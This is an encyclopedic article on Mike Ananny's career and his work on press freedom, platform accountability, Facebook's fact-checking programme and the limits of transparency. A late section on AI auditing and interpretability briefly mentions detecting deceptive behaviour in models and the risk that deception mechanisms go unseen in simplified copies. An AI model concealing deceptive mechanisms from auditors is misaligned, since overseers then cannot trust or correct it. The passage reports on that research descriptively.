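# Mike Ananny: career and work on algorithms, journalism and accountability

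## Training, research posts and collaborators

Mike Ananny is a Canadian scholar of communication and journalism who studies how news organisations, social media companies and artificial intelligence (AI) shape public life. He is an associate professor at the University of Southern California's Annenberg School for Communication and Journalism. Readers outside journalism studies know him mainly for a 2016 article he wrote with the AI scholar Kate Crawford, in which they argue that seeing inside an algorithmic system is not enough to hold it accountable. An algorithmic system includes code and data, along with the people, organisations and rules that build, run and use them. In a supermarket loyalty scheme, for example, software picks the coupons, managers choose what it should promote, shoppers supply data by swiping their cards, and privacy law limits what the chain may keep. Ananny has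 applied the same broad view to press freedom and, more recently, to newsrooms' use of generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video.

### From toy design to the study of the press

Ananny came to journalism from the technical side. According to USC Annenberg's profile *Mike Ananny*, he took a bachelor's degree in human biology and computer science at the University of Toronto and a master's in media arts and sciences at the MIT Media Lab. He then joined the founding research staff of Media Lab Europe, the MIT laboratory's sister institute in Dublin, where he worked in the Everyday Learning group. He has also worked or consulted for the toy makers LEGO and Mattel and the telecoms firm Nortel, helping to turn research prototypes into products. USC's directory of experts gives his background as "software and toy designer". This background may explain why, in his later work, he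 tends to look for a news organisation's values in what its engineers build.

Ananny earned his doctorate in communication at Stanford. From 2006 to 2010 he held a scholarship from the Pierre Elliott Trudeau Foundation, a Canadian charity that supports doctoral students. In a note for its alumni page, he credits the foundation with keeping him anchored in Canadian relationships and issues while he lived in the United States.

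He submitted his dissertation, *A new way to think about press freedom* (2011), under the supervision of Theodore Glasser, a scholar of press ethics. The committee also included Fred Turner, a historian of digital culture. The dissertation examines what press freedom can mean once news travels through online networks as well as through the few organisations that own a printing press or a transmitter. Ananny starts from the idea that freedom means more than being left alone. In his view, a free press depends on the public, markets and the state but also has to keep some distance from them, and the question is how it balances the two.

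For evidence, he studied application programming interfaces (APIs), which let outside programmers call up an organisation's content from their own software. A hobbyist could, for example, use a newspaper's API to build an app that maps its articles. The newspaper gains reach and ideas from outsiders, and sets the terms on which they may use its material. Ananny compared the APIs of *The New York Times*, *The Guardian* and National Public Radio, and identified three ways the organisations used them to manage their distance from programmers and readers. He called this kind of infrastructure "newsware". Three large, well-funded organisations are a narrow base for claims about the press in general, but he mainly wanted a way to describe press autonomy. The thesis became the basis of his book *Networked Press Freedom* (2018).

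By May 2012 Ananny was a postdoctoral researcher at Microsoft Research New England, according to the biography that accompanied his talk *A Public Right to Hear and Press Freedom in an Age of Networked Journalism* (2012). He gave the talk at Harvard's Berkman Center for Internet & Society (now the Berkman Klein Center), where he was a fellow and then a faculty associate between 2010 and 2014, starting before he had finished his doctorate.

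At Microsoft he belonged to the Social Media Collective, a network of social scientists and humanities scholars inside the company's research labs. The group defines its main purpose as bringing a "sociotechnical perspective" to current problems, which means treating people and machines as parts of one system that cannot be understood separately. A supermarket self-checkout, for example, includes a scanner and a scale, but also customers who do work that cashiers used to do and an attendant who helps when a bag triggers an error. Studying only the scanner would not explain why the queue is slow, because the delay also depends on the customers and the attendant.

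Ananny started at USC in August 2012 as an assistant professor. He later held three more fellowships, at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism (2017–18), at Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences (2018–19), and with USC's Society of Fellows in the Humanities (2019–21). His signature on *Tenure Track JOB*, a job announcement he circulated, indicates that he had become an associate professor by the Stanford year. He still held that rank in April 2026, when the University of Washington (2026) announced his lecture on generative AI as a public problem.

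He also has a courtesy appointment in cinematic arts and is affiliated with USC's group in science and technology studies. That field examines how social life shapes science and technology, and the reverse. A researcher might ask whose journeys planners had in mind when they drew a bus route, and how people then chose homes and jobs along it. Much of Ananny's vocabulary comes from the field, including "infrastructure", which he uses to mean the equipment and routines that people rely on and rarely notice until they fail.

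At USC he co-directs a research collective called Media As SocioTechnical Systems (MASTS) and the AI for Media & Storytelling initiative. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's profile lists the initiative as part of the USC Center on Generative AI and Society; Wisconsin also lists him as a faculty associate. According to CJR's contributor note *Mike Ananny and Matt Pearce*, the initiative's working group on "synthetic journalism" is co-led by Pearce, a former *Los Angeles Times* reporter and union president who now directs policy at Rebuild Local News. USC Annenberg says Ananny's next book, on the public power of silence and of absences in the media, is in preparation and under contract with Yale University Press.

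### Knowing Machines and the other collaborators

Crawford is a professor at USC and the author of *Atlas of AI* (2021), a book on the politics and environmental harms of AI. She writes with Ananny and leads their largest joint project, Knowing Machines, with Ananny and the lawyer Jason Schultz as co-leads. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation funds the project, and the Engelberg Center at New York University's law school lists it as one of its own.

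The project studies how people train machine-learning systems, software that derives its rules from examples. It focuses mainly on training datasets, the collections of those examples, and their role in making "ground truth", the answers that a system treats as correct. If the people who labelled a set of photographs marked a certain bird as a sparrow, the system will learn to call it a sparrow even if they were wrong, and such errors are much more serious when the labels classify people.

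The team has included the computer scientist Sasha Luccioni, the data journalist Christo Buschek, who shared a Pulitzer Prize for an investigation of mass detention in China, and the artists Vladan Joler and Jer Thorp. *The Problem of Zombie Datasets*, a 2021 paper by Ananny, Crawford, Schultz and three colleagues, deals with datasets that stay in use after their makers have withdrawn them, and proposes a procedure for retiring them. Crawford and Ananny also edited a field guide to working with datasets, written by Sarah Ciston and published in February 2023. Both works are on the Knowing Machines reading list. The team also has a podcast, the Engelberg Center's *What Lives Inside Our Datasets*, which opens with a conversation between Crawford and Ananny.

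Schultz, who contributes legal expertise to the project, is a professor of clinical law at New York University. He directs the Technology Law & Policy Clinic there and works on how older bodies of law, such as copyright, privacy and civil rights, can adapt to new technologies. His own paper for the project concerns the right of publicity, a person's control over commercial uses of their likeness, as a basis for regulating facial recognition. In the Engelberg Center's podcast episode *9 ways to see a dataset*, members of the team each read an essay on a dataset. Schultz asked what can be learned about copyright from LAION, a vast public collection of links to captioned images. Ananny, whose essay was titled "Datasets as Institutions", is more interested than Schultz in how the people behind a dataset are organised, while Schultz focuses on what the law allows.

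Jake Karr, the deputy director of Schultz's clinic, worked with Ananny on a study of AI in journalism. The study concerns newsrooms' intellectual property, ethics and working routines, and Ananny discusses it in the Engelberg Center's episode *Synthetic Media*. Karr is a lawyer who focuses on free expression, surveillance and transparency, and was previously a fellow at Columbia's Knight First Amendment Institute.

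Outside Knowing Machines, Ananny wrote the 2020 article *Anticipatory news infrastructures* with the information scholar Megan Finn. The citation index Rankless lists it among his more cited papers. The article looks at the systems journalists build for signs of what they expect future publics to be. For example, a newsroom that sets up automatic earthquake alerts has already decided what sort of event its readers will need to hear about quickly.

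### Platforms, and the work with Tarleton Gillespie

Tarleton Gillespie, another member of the Social Media Collective, is a leading scholar of platforms. A platform is an online service, such as a social network or an app store, that hosts and ranks what others publish. Gillespie and Ananny contributed to the same academic blog, and in 2016 they wrote a paper together for a conference at the Oxford Internet Institute. In September 2018 they discussed platforms with the legal scholar Kate Klonick at a public event listed on Data & Society's page on Ananny.

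Ananny and Gillespie's *Public Platforms* extends the word "platform" to services like Uber and Airbnb, which match buyers with sellers. Ananny and Gillespie ask how such companies come to answer for what they do in a country like the United States, where they are lightly regulated. This is the question of algorithmic accountability, which means making those who build or run an algorithmic system answer for its effects and correct them. They argue that accountability mostly comes through "public shocks", incidents that suddenly show people how much they depend on a private service and anger them enough to force a response.

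Their main case is Uber's surge pricing, a formula that multiplies fares when demand is high. When Hurricane Sandy flooded New York's subway in late October 2012, demand for cars jumped and fares reportedly more than doubled. Customers complained of price gouging. Uber defended the increase as a way to get more drivers onto the road, then dropped it on 1 November. For about a day it paid drivers double and gave up its 20 per cent cut, at a reported cost of $100,000. New York's attorney general opened an investigation, and in July 2014 Uber agreed to keep fares in an emergency below those of the three most expensive days of the previous two months. The company extended the policy to the whole United States but not abroad. That December, as people fled a hostage crisis in central Sydney, fares rose to as much as four times normal. After more criticism, Uber dropped the surge, offered free rides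 out of the business district and refunds for rides taken at the higher fares, and later apologised.

Ananny and Gillespie doubt that this episode shows accountability at work, even though people complained, an official stepped in and the company changed its rule. Anger of this sort focuses on one company and one incident, and it fades quickly. Users of a personalised service also find it hard to tell how many others have been treated the same way, which makes it hard to act together. Capping prices in emergencies implies that surge pricing is acceptable the rest of the time, and it requires somebody to decide what counts as an emergency. When a blizzard threatened New York, Uber left that decision to the authorities, saying it would apply the cap only if they declared a state of emergency.

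Ananny and Gillespie also suspect that Uber studied its past prices and chose a cap that would rarely take effect. This is plausible, but they offer no pricing data to support it. Not every outcry ends in a concession. In the abstract *Exceptional Platforms*, Gillespie and Ananny mention residents of quiet Los Angeles streets who complained, and even filed fake collision reports, after Google's navigation app Waze sent commuters past their homes. Google refused to change the app and blamed the city's planning. These cases show that public anger can change what a company does, but a few famous episodes can't show how often that happens.

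Ananny and Gillespie borrow an idea from urban planning as an alternative to waiting for the next shock. Californian authorities may charge a property developer a fee for a project's effects on the public, but in 1987 the US Supreme Court required them to show an "essential nexus", a real connection between the condition they impose and the harm the project does. They propose looking for a similar nexus between a platform's private actions and its public responsibilities. On that model, a city that could show how ride prices affect people's ability to escape a flood would have grounds to set terms for the platform before a flood happened.

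One difficulty with the comparison is that planners can count the cars a building brings to one place, whereas a platform's effects are spread over many users who each see something different. Another is that some planning terms have been misused. Ananny and Gillespie themselves point to "blight", a label for run-down districts that cities often used to justify removing Black residents.

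## Algorithms and press freedom

A platform's decisions about which things belong together are harder to notice than Uber's surge multiplier, which riders could see on their screens. Ananny wrote one of his early articles about such a decision. On 13 April 2011, he was installing Grindr, a dating and social app for gay and bisexual men, from Google's Android Marketplace. The first app on the store's list of "related" and "relevant" apps was Sex Offender Search, which helps parents find registered offenders nearby. His article appeared in *The Atlantic*, and the Canadian magazine Xtra republished it as *The curious connection between apps for gay men and sex offenders*.

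### What an algorithm connects

Ananny later gave a general account of such systems in *Toward an Ethics of Algorithms* (2016). He defines a "networked information algorithm" as an assemblage of code, practices and norms, set within institutions, that can create, sustain and give meaning to relationships among people and data. It acts partly on its own, and people can observe very little of what it does. The Marketplace's list qualifies because it depends on Google's software, on the developers who describe their apps and on the staff who define the store's categories, whereas a program that sorts files on one student's laptop would not qualify. Ananny asks whom such an algorithm brings together, which people and things it treats as alike, and how it affects the timing of what people do.

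The list brought together men looking for other men and parents worried about predators, though neither group had chosen the association. Each user saw it alone and could not tell who else had seen it or might want to complain. Ananny imagines a man who has told nobody that he is attracted to men and hopes Grindr will be a low-risk first step. The man might find the pairing ridiculous and install the app anyway, or he might give up because he fears that someone is tracking him and linking him to sex offenders. In the reverse case, a person installing Sex Offender Search sees Grindr listed as related and takes this as evidence that gay men abuse children, a claim that repeated studies have rejected.

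Google did not publish its store's method for identifying similar apps, so one can only guess why it linked these two. Ananny considered four explanations. A human curator might have paired them. The software might have treated their categories, "Social" and "Lifestyle", as close, although both categories contained many other apps. It might have matched words in the descriptions, but the only word the two descriptions shared was "sex", which also appeared in the description of a marine biology app. Or many people might have installed both apps, which he thought unlikely because the audiences were so different.

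The last explanation deserves more weight than he gave it. Recommendation software often looks for an overlap that is larger than chance would produce, even if it is small. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a store has a million users and 1,000 of them have each app. By chance, about one person would have both. If ten people did, the software could rank the apps as closely related because of those ten. The store could therefore display a prejudice even if nobody involved held it, and users who think of software as neutral may take the result as a fact about gay men. Ananny calls such background systems "associational infrastructures", and wants critics to examine why a store links two items as well as whether it should sell them.

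The list appeared just as a user was deciding whether to install the app, so a correction a week later would not help a man who had already backed out. Ananny's own complaint spread quickly, and by 15 April the blog Boing Boing had quoted it in *Why does Android marketplace link apps for gay men and apps for sex offenders?* (2011). But he was a researcher with posts at Microsoft and Harvard who could write for a national magazine, and few of the people at risk could have done the same. He does not say how many users saw the pairing or were put off by it, so the harms he describes are plausible but unmeasured.

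### From a right to speak to a right to hear

In *Networked Press Freedom*, Ananny asks what becomes of a free press when news also reaches people through ranked and personalised lists. He describes a public right to hear, meaning the public's freedom to encounter the people and ideas it needs to govern itself. He thinks the familiar view, that the press is free when journalists can publish without interference, confuses this right with journalists' freedom from constraint.

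In a chapter on the democratic case for that right, Ananny starts from the idea that individual freedom grows out of social relationships. If a town has lead in its water, a resident cannot sensibly decide whether to drink it, or whom to elect as mayor, until somebody tells her about the lead. Everyone in the town may be free to speak and the test results may still reach nobody, so free speech has to involve more than individuals competing for attention. Ananny then argues from US Supreme Court cases that the law gives some basis for treating the press as an institution that could serve listeners. He adds that silence can also help people hear, as when a newsroom holds back an unconfirmed rumour about the water.

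One of the cases concerns the fairness doctrine, which from 1949 to 1987 required American broadcasters to cover controversial public issues and air contrasting views. The Supreme Court upheld it in *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969). According to Stephens's review *Mike Ananny, Networked Press Freedom* (2019), Ananny reads the decision as explicitly affirming a public right to hear.

If press freedom includes the public's right to hear, it depends on whatever lies between the reporter and the reader. An accurate, uncensored story may still go unread because a feed ranks it below celebrity news, or reach readers too late because an alert arrives after a vote. Ananny had argued in his dissertation that press freedom comes from a balance between the press's separation from other parties and its dependence on them. The book adds platforms and their engineers to those parties.

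Ananny takes his evidence from the trade press, which he describes as "the stories that journalists tell themselves about themselves". The publisher mentions ten years of journalists' writing about news and technology, while Stephens gives the sample as almost 3,000 stories selected over six years. These stories are good evidence of what journalists worried about, but much weaker evidence of what readers failed to hear. Ananny sorts the pressures he finds under twelve headings, including analytics, timing, security, revenue and facts.

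An earlier study with Crawford, *A Liminal Press*, looks at the same dependence from the software side. "Liminal" means in between, and refers to people outside news organisations who shape how news circulates. In 2011 and 2012, Ananny and Crawford interviewed senior designers, programmers and decision-makers at eight services, including Google News, Storify, Zite and AOL Editions. The interviews took place in four American cities and in Cambridge, England.

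Ananny and Crawford report in Nieman Lab's *Designer or journalist* (2014) that many of the designers they interviewed claimed little or no connection to journalism. One at AOL said that he was "building an entertainment product". Zite's co-founder would never consider a story about the actor Lindsay Lohan important, whatever an editor thought, and hoped that apps like his would teach reporters what people were talking about. The designers also saw limits to their own power. A colleague at AOL called Apple the real gatekeeper, because it had kept their app out of its Newsstand section for aggregating other people's content. The interviews record what designers said they valued, and Ananny and Crawford did not test what the apps showed to readers. The sample is also early, and both Zite and Storify have since closed.

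An old objection to any right to hear is that it could let the state direct the press. The philosopher Alexander Meiklejohn wrote in 1948 that what matters is that "everything worth saying shall be said", but somebody has to judge what is worth saying, and that could be the state. Outside broadcasting, American law has been wary of giving the state this power. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. Even in broadcasting, the Federal Communications Commission dropped the fairness doctrine after concluding that it discouraged stations from covering controversy.

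Ananny refuses to name one judge or one correct idea of the public. When someone says that the public needs a free press, he wants people to ask what kind of public, what kind of freedom and what kind of press. A public that wants reasoned agreement needs different things than one that wants its conflicts aired. Stephens finds this unsatisfying because Ananny presents several theories and commits to none. Stephens also notes that Ananny ends the book by urging the press to reassert its moral authority against technology companies. That risks making journalists heroes again, even though Ananny treats those companies as part of the press throughout the book.

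Ananny can fairly point out that the people who design feeds already choose what most users will see. But a right usually defines what somebody owes to somebody else. Suppose two editors in the town disagree about whether the lead story should displace election coverage. His questions would help them explain why they disagree, but wouldn't establish what the residents are entitled to. The right to hear therefore works better as a test for editors and designers than as a rule for a court to enforce.

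### Governing speech by likelihoods

In *Probably Speech, Maybe Free*, a 2019 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia, Ananny argues that platforms rarely make yes-or-no choices about what people hear, and mostly make speech more or less likely to circulate. Whether a platform removes a post depends on whether users flag it, whether software recognises it and how a moderator interprets the rules. In 2019 Facebook offered its interface in 111 languages but could detect hate speech automatically in only 30, so a ban on hate speech was much weaker in the others.

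Thresholds turn these likelihoods into decisions. Facebook staff at first declined to remove the conspiracy broadcaster Alex Jones from Instagram because at least 30 per cent of an account's content had to violate the rules at a given moment for it to be removed. They also reviewed 560 comments on the account and found that only 23 broke the rules. Ananny points out that the test covered a single moment, not what the account had done over its lifetime.

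The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) found that Amazon's face-recognition tool wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with people who had been arrested. The ACLU blamed Amazon for setting the tool's default confidence threshold at 80 per cent. Amazon replied that police should require at least 95 per cent, and blamed the customer for leaving the default unchanged.

A calculation with invented figures shows what is at stake in setting such a threshold. A platform receives 10,000 posts, of which 500 break its rules. Its software scores each post from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to break the rules, and the platform removes every post that scores at or above the threshold.

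| Removal threshold | Violations removed | Violations missed | Permitted posts wrongly removed | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 300 | 200 | 95 | 295 |
| 0.7 | 400 | 100 | 190 | 290 |
| 0.5 | 450 | 50 | 475 | 525 |

The platform could truthfully advertise 97 per cent accuracy at both 0.9 and 0.7. Yet lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 halves the number of violations users have to put up with and doubles the number of people who lose a permitted post. At 0.5, more than half of the removals are mistakes. The totals also don't show who bears the errors. Suppose that, at 0.7, half of the 190 wrong removals fall on speakers of a dialect that the software often misclassifies, and that these speakers wrote 950 of the 9,500 permitted posts. They would lose one in ten of their permitted posts, while everyone else would lose about one in ninety.

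Ananny wants the public to be able to challenge such numbers. He asks whether platforms should be held accountable for their error rates and thresholds as well as for single mistakes, whether groups under attack should be spared the errors, and whether companies that spread risk unfairly should pay a "probability tax". He does not work out how these ideas would be put into practice.

He also uses "probability" for several different things. Amazon's 80 per cent was a similarity score, while Instagram's 30 per cent was a share of an account's content. This looseness leads him to misstate a Facebook figure. He asks who suffers from the other 20 per cent when Facebook's fact-checking "catches 80 percent of falsities", but the figure, which he quotes correctly earlier in the essay, was the reduction in future views of stories already rated false. It does not measure how many falsehoods went unchecked.

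The central idea has held up better than the details. In *Governing Online Speech*, the legal scholar Evelyn Douek (2021) likewise treats probability as one of two principles now central to governing online speech. The other is proportionality, which means weighing the interest in a post against other interests of society. Douek argues that platforms cannot avoid errors at their scale, so they should decide openly which kind they prefer.

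### Facebook and the fact-checkers

While studying Facebook's fact-checking programme, Ananny had learned that the company's partners could not check the 80 per cent figure. Facebook started the programme in December 2016 with ABC News, the Associated Press, FactCheck.org, PolitiFact and Snopes. For *The partnership press* (2018), a report for Columbia's Tow Center, Ananny interviewed six people from four of the partner organisations and two outsiders who knew the programme well, between August 2017 and January 2018. He quoted nobody by name, because several had agreed to talk only anonymously and Facebook had barred partners from speaking about the arrangement.

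Facebook used reports from users and its own software to find possibly false stories, and listed them on a private dashboard in order of "popularity". The partners chose stories from the list, checked them in their usual way and attached their findings. According to the company's own account in *Hard Questions* (2018), Facebook showed stories they rated false to fewer people, warned anyone who tried to share them and displayed the fact-check underneath.

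The partners controlled their own judgments but had almost no say in the dashboard, which Facebook had designed without them. One had asked "a hundred ways to Sunday" what popularity meant and never found out. Another suspected that false stories that earned advertising money never reached the list, but could not prove it. One counted 2,200 to 2,300 stories in the queue and thought about three-quarters were duplicates. One partner had completed about 90 stories through the programme in a year, and another put its usual turnaround at 24 to 36 hours.

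Facebook began offering to pay its fact-checking partners around June 2017. Some refused the money to protect their independence, while others saw it as fair payment for work the company was using. Ananny also warned of "practice capture", in which Facebook's software learns from the checkers' choices and gradually narrows the work left to them, though he had no evidence that this had happened yet. He recommended, among other things, that the partners build such tools together so that they could share responsibility for the results.

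Eight interviews, without access to the dashboard, cannot establish whether the programme reduced misinformation. Researchers at Stanford, New York University and Microsoft Research came closer, as Poynter's *Measuring Facebook's fact-checking effort* describes. They tracked interactions with 570 sites known for false news between January 2015 and July 2018. Interactions rose on both Facebook and Twitter during 2016, then fell sharply on Facebook from early 2017 while continuing to rise on Twitter. The partnership may have contributed to the fall, but Facebook was also making other changes to its news feed at the time. The fact-checkers gave the partnership a lukewarm average rating of 3.5 out of 5, in results that Poynter (2018) published in December.

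The programme still grew, and by the end of 2018 it had 35 partners in 24 countries, by Poynter's count. By then, fact-checkers could also check images and videos, as several of Ananny's interviewees had wanted. The programme later passed 50 partners working in 42 languages, according to the National Observer. The lack of information persisted, and the British fact-checking charity Full Fact reported that it could gauge how many people its checks reached only from visits to its own website.

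Facebook's parent company, Meta, announced in January 2025 that it would end the programme in the United States, and did so in April. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that the fact-checkers had been too politically biased. Meta replaced them with Community Notes, in which users write the corrections and a note appears only if enough people who usually disagree with one another rate it helpful.

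## Why seeing inside a system is not enough to hold it accountable

Facebook's fact-checking partners never found out how the company ranked the stories on their dashboard. In *Seeing without knowing*, published in *New Media & Society* online in 2016 and in print in 2018, Ananny and Crawford had already questioned whether this kind of knowledge is enough to hold a company to account.

Ananny and Kate Crawford use the term "transparency ideal" for the belief that seeing how a system works gives people the knowledge and power they need to govern it. On this view, people who observe a system can collect facts about it, learn how it works, judge it and make its owners change it. Restaurant inspections work this way. An inspector who finds mice in the kitchen has the training to know what they mean and the legal power to close the restaurant, whereas a diner who sees the same mice can only leave.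 People who call for transparency often assume that observers will have both the training and the power to act on what they see.

Ananny and Crawford trace the ideal of transparency to the Enlightenment. In 1766 Sweden gave publishers a legal right to see government records, and in the 1790s the philosopher Jeremy Bentham held that people behave better the more closely others watch them. Visibility was also used to dominate people, as when New York's eighteenth-century "Lantern Laws" made enslaved Black, mixed-race and Indigenous people carry lamps after dark unless a white person was with them. In the twentieth century, American lawmakers required disclosure through freedom of information law, lending rules and food labels.

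### Ten limits

Exposure changes little if the people exposed can safely ignore it. Ananny and Crawford give the example of data brokers, who trade in personal information and have so far withstood calls for openness, partly because it is hard to trace a fact about someone to its source. Exposure can also hurt people who have done nothing wrong. The Underground Railroad, for example, the network that helped enslaved Americans escape, depended on secrecy. Companies similarly argue that openness would give away trade secrets or help people cheat.

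An organisation can obey a disclosure rule and still hide what matters, for example by handing investigators hundreds of reams of printed records. People arguing about openness also tend to present a false choice between publishing everything and publishing nothing. WikiLeaks released its whole database of Afghan war logs, and accepted some redactions only because its newspaper partners demanded them. Edward Snowden instead gave his surveillance files to journalists he trusted and let them decide what the public needed to see.

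Disclosure leaves individuals to find the information, interpret it and work out what to do about it, as if they had unlimited time. It may not make them trust the organisation, and Ananny and Crawford found little good empirical work showing that it does. The people who hold information can also distrust those who would receive it. Leonardo da Vinci kept his submarine designs secret because he feared that people would use them for murder at sea. Experts also have reasons to limit what outsiders see, since control over specialist knowledge is part of what makes a profession. Some interests exploit scientific openness, as tobacco companies did when they used public data to keep producing other explanations for the effects of smoking.

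Seeing a system's parts is also different from understanding how it behaves. Ananny and Crawford draw on research into how children learn, a subject familiar to Ananny, a former toy designer. Children learn how complex systems work by building and changing them, and the makers of some construction kits deliberately hide certain mechanisms while letting children manipulate others.

Sometimes a system's own makers cannot explain it. Google's photo app tagged Black people as "gorillas". The usual guess was that the software had been trained on too few Black faces, but Google's system had earlier mistaken people of all races for dogs. According to Ananny and Crawford, the engineers had total access to the design but could not pinpoint the fault. An outsider reading the same code would probably not have found it either.

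Systems also change. Code, training data and test data published today may not show how a system will behave next month if it keeps learning, or if its users and settings change.

### Looking across a system

Ananny and Crawford propose looking across a system instead of inside it. Because Ananny's definition of an algorithm already includes practices and institutions as well as code, no single part explains what the system does, and an observer has to follow the connections between the parts. They take support from pragmatism, the philosophical tradition that judges an idea by how it works in practice. They then turn each limit into a question for anyone designing a form of accountability. In plain words, the questions are these:

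| Limit of transparency | Question for accountability |
|---|---|
| The powerful can ignore exposure | Who has the power to sit out bad publicity? |
| Exposure can do harm | Who risks suffering harm, and who risks causing it? |
| Disclosure can bury what matters | Where does attention go when there is too much to read? |
| Secrecy or total openness is a false choice | Which kind and degree of visibility would bring the result people want? |
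| Individuals carry the burden | Do they have the motive, skills and contacts to oversee the system together? |
| Openness may not build trust | Who trusts or suspects whom, and where would openness help? |
| Experts guard their field | Whose expertise counts, and how did it gain that authority? |
| Seeing is not understanding | Who can experiment with the system and change it, as well as watch it? |
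| Makers may not understand their own system | Do they understand it well enough to use it, or to build it at all? |
| Systems change over time | Who is responsible for what the system did at each stage? |

The questions can be applied to a hypothetical warehouse chain that filters job applications with software it trained on the records of past workers. The software scores applicants from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to stay for a year. The chain publishes the code and the data, with names removed, and anyone who reads them can see that the software gives lower scores to people who have spent more than a year out of work.

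The chain receives thirty applications for every job, so it can withstand bad publicity. Unless a regulator or a union can force a change, the penalty for career gaps will remain even though everyone can see it. Applicants would also struggle to oversee the filter together, because a rejected applicant would have to read the code and find others it rejected for the same reason while looking for work. A union or an advice charity could do this for them if the chain had to send it the records.

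The chain retrains its software every month, so somebody rejected in March who reads the July version may see a different rule from the one that rejected them. The chain would need to keep every version and record which one scored each person. Local managers set the cut-off outside the code. They raise it in quiet months and lower it before Christmas, so an applicant who scores 60 might get an interview in November and a rejection in February. Anyone who wants to hold the chain accountable has to examine the managers' choices as well as the software.

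### The case for disclosure

*Seeing without knowing* is a conceptual article that reports no new data, and Ananny and Crawford take their cases from other people's work. They accept that accountability may require access to code and argue only that access is not enough. That makes their thesis easy to defend, but it leaves open how much access a given case requires. They call their alternative a sketch and leave applying it to a real system for later.

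Looking across a system also requires more disclosure than looking inside it. Nobody outside the warehouse chain could learn about the managers' cut-offs unless somebody revealed them. The legal scholar Sonia Katyal rightly insists in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that accountability is "impossible without some forms of transparency". She looks to whistleblowers, whom the law already relies on in other fields where outsiders cannot see what happens.

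Kemper and Kolkman (2019), in *Transparent to whom?*, supply some of the evidence that Ananny and Crawford lack. They argue that transparency achieves little without a critical audience able and willing to examine what it can see. They draw on fieldwork that followed eight models in government and industry over two and a half years. One was the 2050 Calculator, a British government model of energy use and emissions. Its developers made it open-source, then noticed that very few people looked at the documentation. They also felt that people had become less inclined to contest the results, apparently because openness itself made the model credible.

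Expert reviewers can have blind spots too. The US Congressional Budget Office, which reviewed the British pensions model Pensim2, was well qualified because it used a model of the same type. Kemper and Kolkman point out that this also made it unlikely to question whether that type was suitable. Pensim2's developers said that they did not know parts of it well, and one had "no idea" how colleagues had arrived at some of its parameters. These are insiders' impressions, and nobody compared the 2050 Calculator with a closed version to see which drew more criticism.

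The strongest defence of disclosure is Cofone and Strandburg's *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026). A principal-agent problem arises when someone who should act for others knows more than they do and can exploit that for private benefit. Cofone and Strandburg, both law professors, treat employers and lenders as agents of the public because the law gives them duties such as not discriminating. They argue that companies that plead trade secrecy, or warn that applicants will game the system, may be hiding poor work. They therefore want regulators to decide what a company must disclose, to whom and when. They agree with Ananny and Crawford that the choice between secrecy and total openness is a false one, but conclude that lawmakers should demand more disclosure.

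They would begin with a system's error profile, the rate of each kind of mistake for different groups. Suppose 500 women and 500 men who apply to the warehouse chain could do the job, and the software rejects 200 of the women and 100 of the men. The published code never mentions sex, but the error rates, 40 per cent for women and 20 per cent for men, show that something in the filter disadvantages women. The career-gap rule would be a likely cause. The chain could publish these rates without telling rivals how its software works or telling applicants how to beat it.

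In practice the chain would struggle to calculate these error rates, because it never learns how the people it rejected would have performed. Cofone and Strandburg reply that the share of women and men who pass the filter is still observable, and a marked difference could oblige the chain to justify itself. They add that if a company cannot produce any error profile for a system that affects people's lives, regulators might ban the system until it can. This addresses the complaint that disclosure lacks power, because a bad or missing answer has consequences.

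Cofone and Strandburg say they simply assume that disclosure to the public, or to an oversight body acting for it, will lead to accountability. Ananny and Crawford dispute that assumption. Cofone and Strandburg concede that securing accountability is a hard problem of its own, and that auditors and agencies may also put their own interests first.

Other researchers would rather give auditors deeper access than make more information public. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper and colleagues (2024) distinguish three kinds of access. With black-box access, auditors can only query a system and observe its answers. White-box access also lets them examine its internal workings, and "outside-the-box" access covers documents, data and details of how the company uses the system. Only outside-the-box access would be likely to reveal the warehouse managers' cut-offs.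 *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs at least black-box access, and warns that very broad access could expose trade secrets or help attackers.

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues come closest to looking across a system. They argue that public transparency alone cannot justify trust in the most capable AI systems, because many details are rightly confidential and take expertise to interpret. The auditors they propose would interview staff and read governance records as well as test models. Since an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, the paper proposes that findings expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. It also proposes four levels of assurance but says the top two are not yet feasible. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level.

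### What engineers can now explain

The photo-tagging engineers would have more tools today. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify the computations inside a neural network that produce its behaviour. One tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that redescribes the first one's internal activity as a set of simpler features, which people can then try to label. One feature might respond to pictures of borzois. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that by mid-2024 researchers could extract such features from models with billions of parameters. Researchers have also used internal activity to detect deceptive behaviour that standard tests had missed. In principle, an engineer could now look for the features that respond to a mislabelled photograph, suppress one and see whether the label changes.

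Such explanations are still incomplete and take a lot of time and computing power to produce. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that its method for tracing the reasoning steps of its model Claude captured only a fraction of the computation, even on short, simple prompts. People needed a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words. Barez and colleagues report that one such technique can take thousands of hours of processor time on a nine-billion-parameter model, and they consider it impractical for the largest models.

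They also warn that researchers often study a simplified copy of a model. The original may contain a mechanism for deception even if researchers find none in the copy. Several explanations can also fit the same behaviour. The technical limit that Ananny and Crawford described in 2016 has therefore eased but not disappeared. Even with a complete explanation of the warehouse software, the managers could still move the cut-off.

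### Disclosure backed by fines

The European Union's AI Act tests a different limit of transparency, that disclosure can be disconnected from the power to act on it. Developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, have had duties under the Act since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. As WSGR Data Advisor (2026) explains, the Commission can demand documents, get access to models for evaluation and order developers to reduce risks. It can also fine them up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. An implementing regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lets the Commission appoint independent experts and ask for source code. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that developers also risk fines for sending incomplete or misleading documents.

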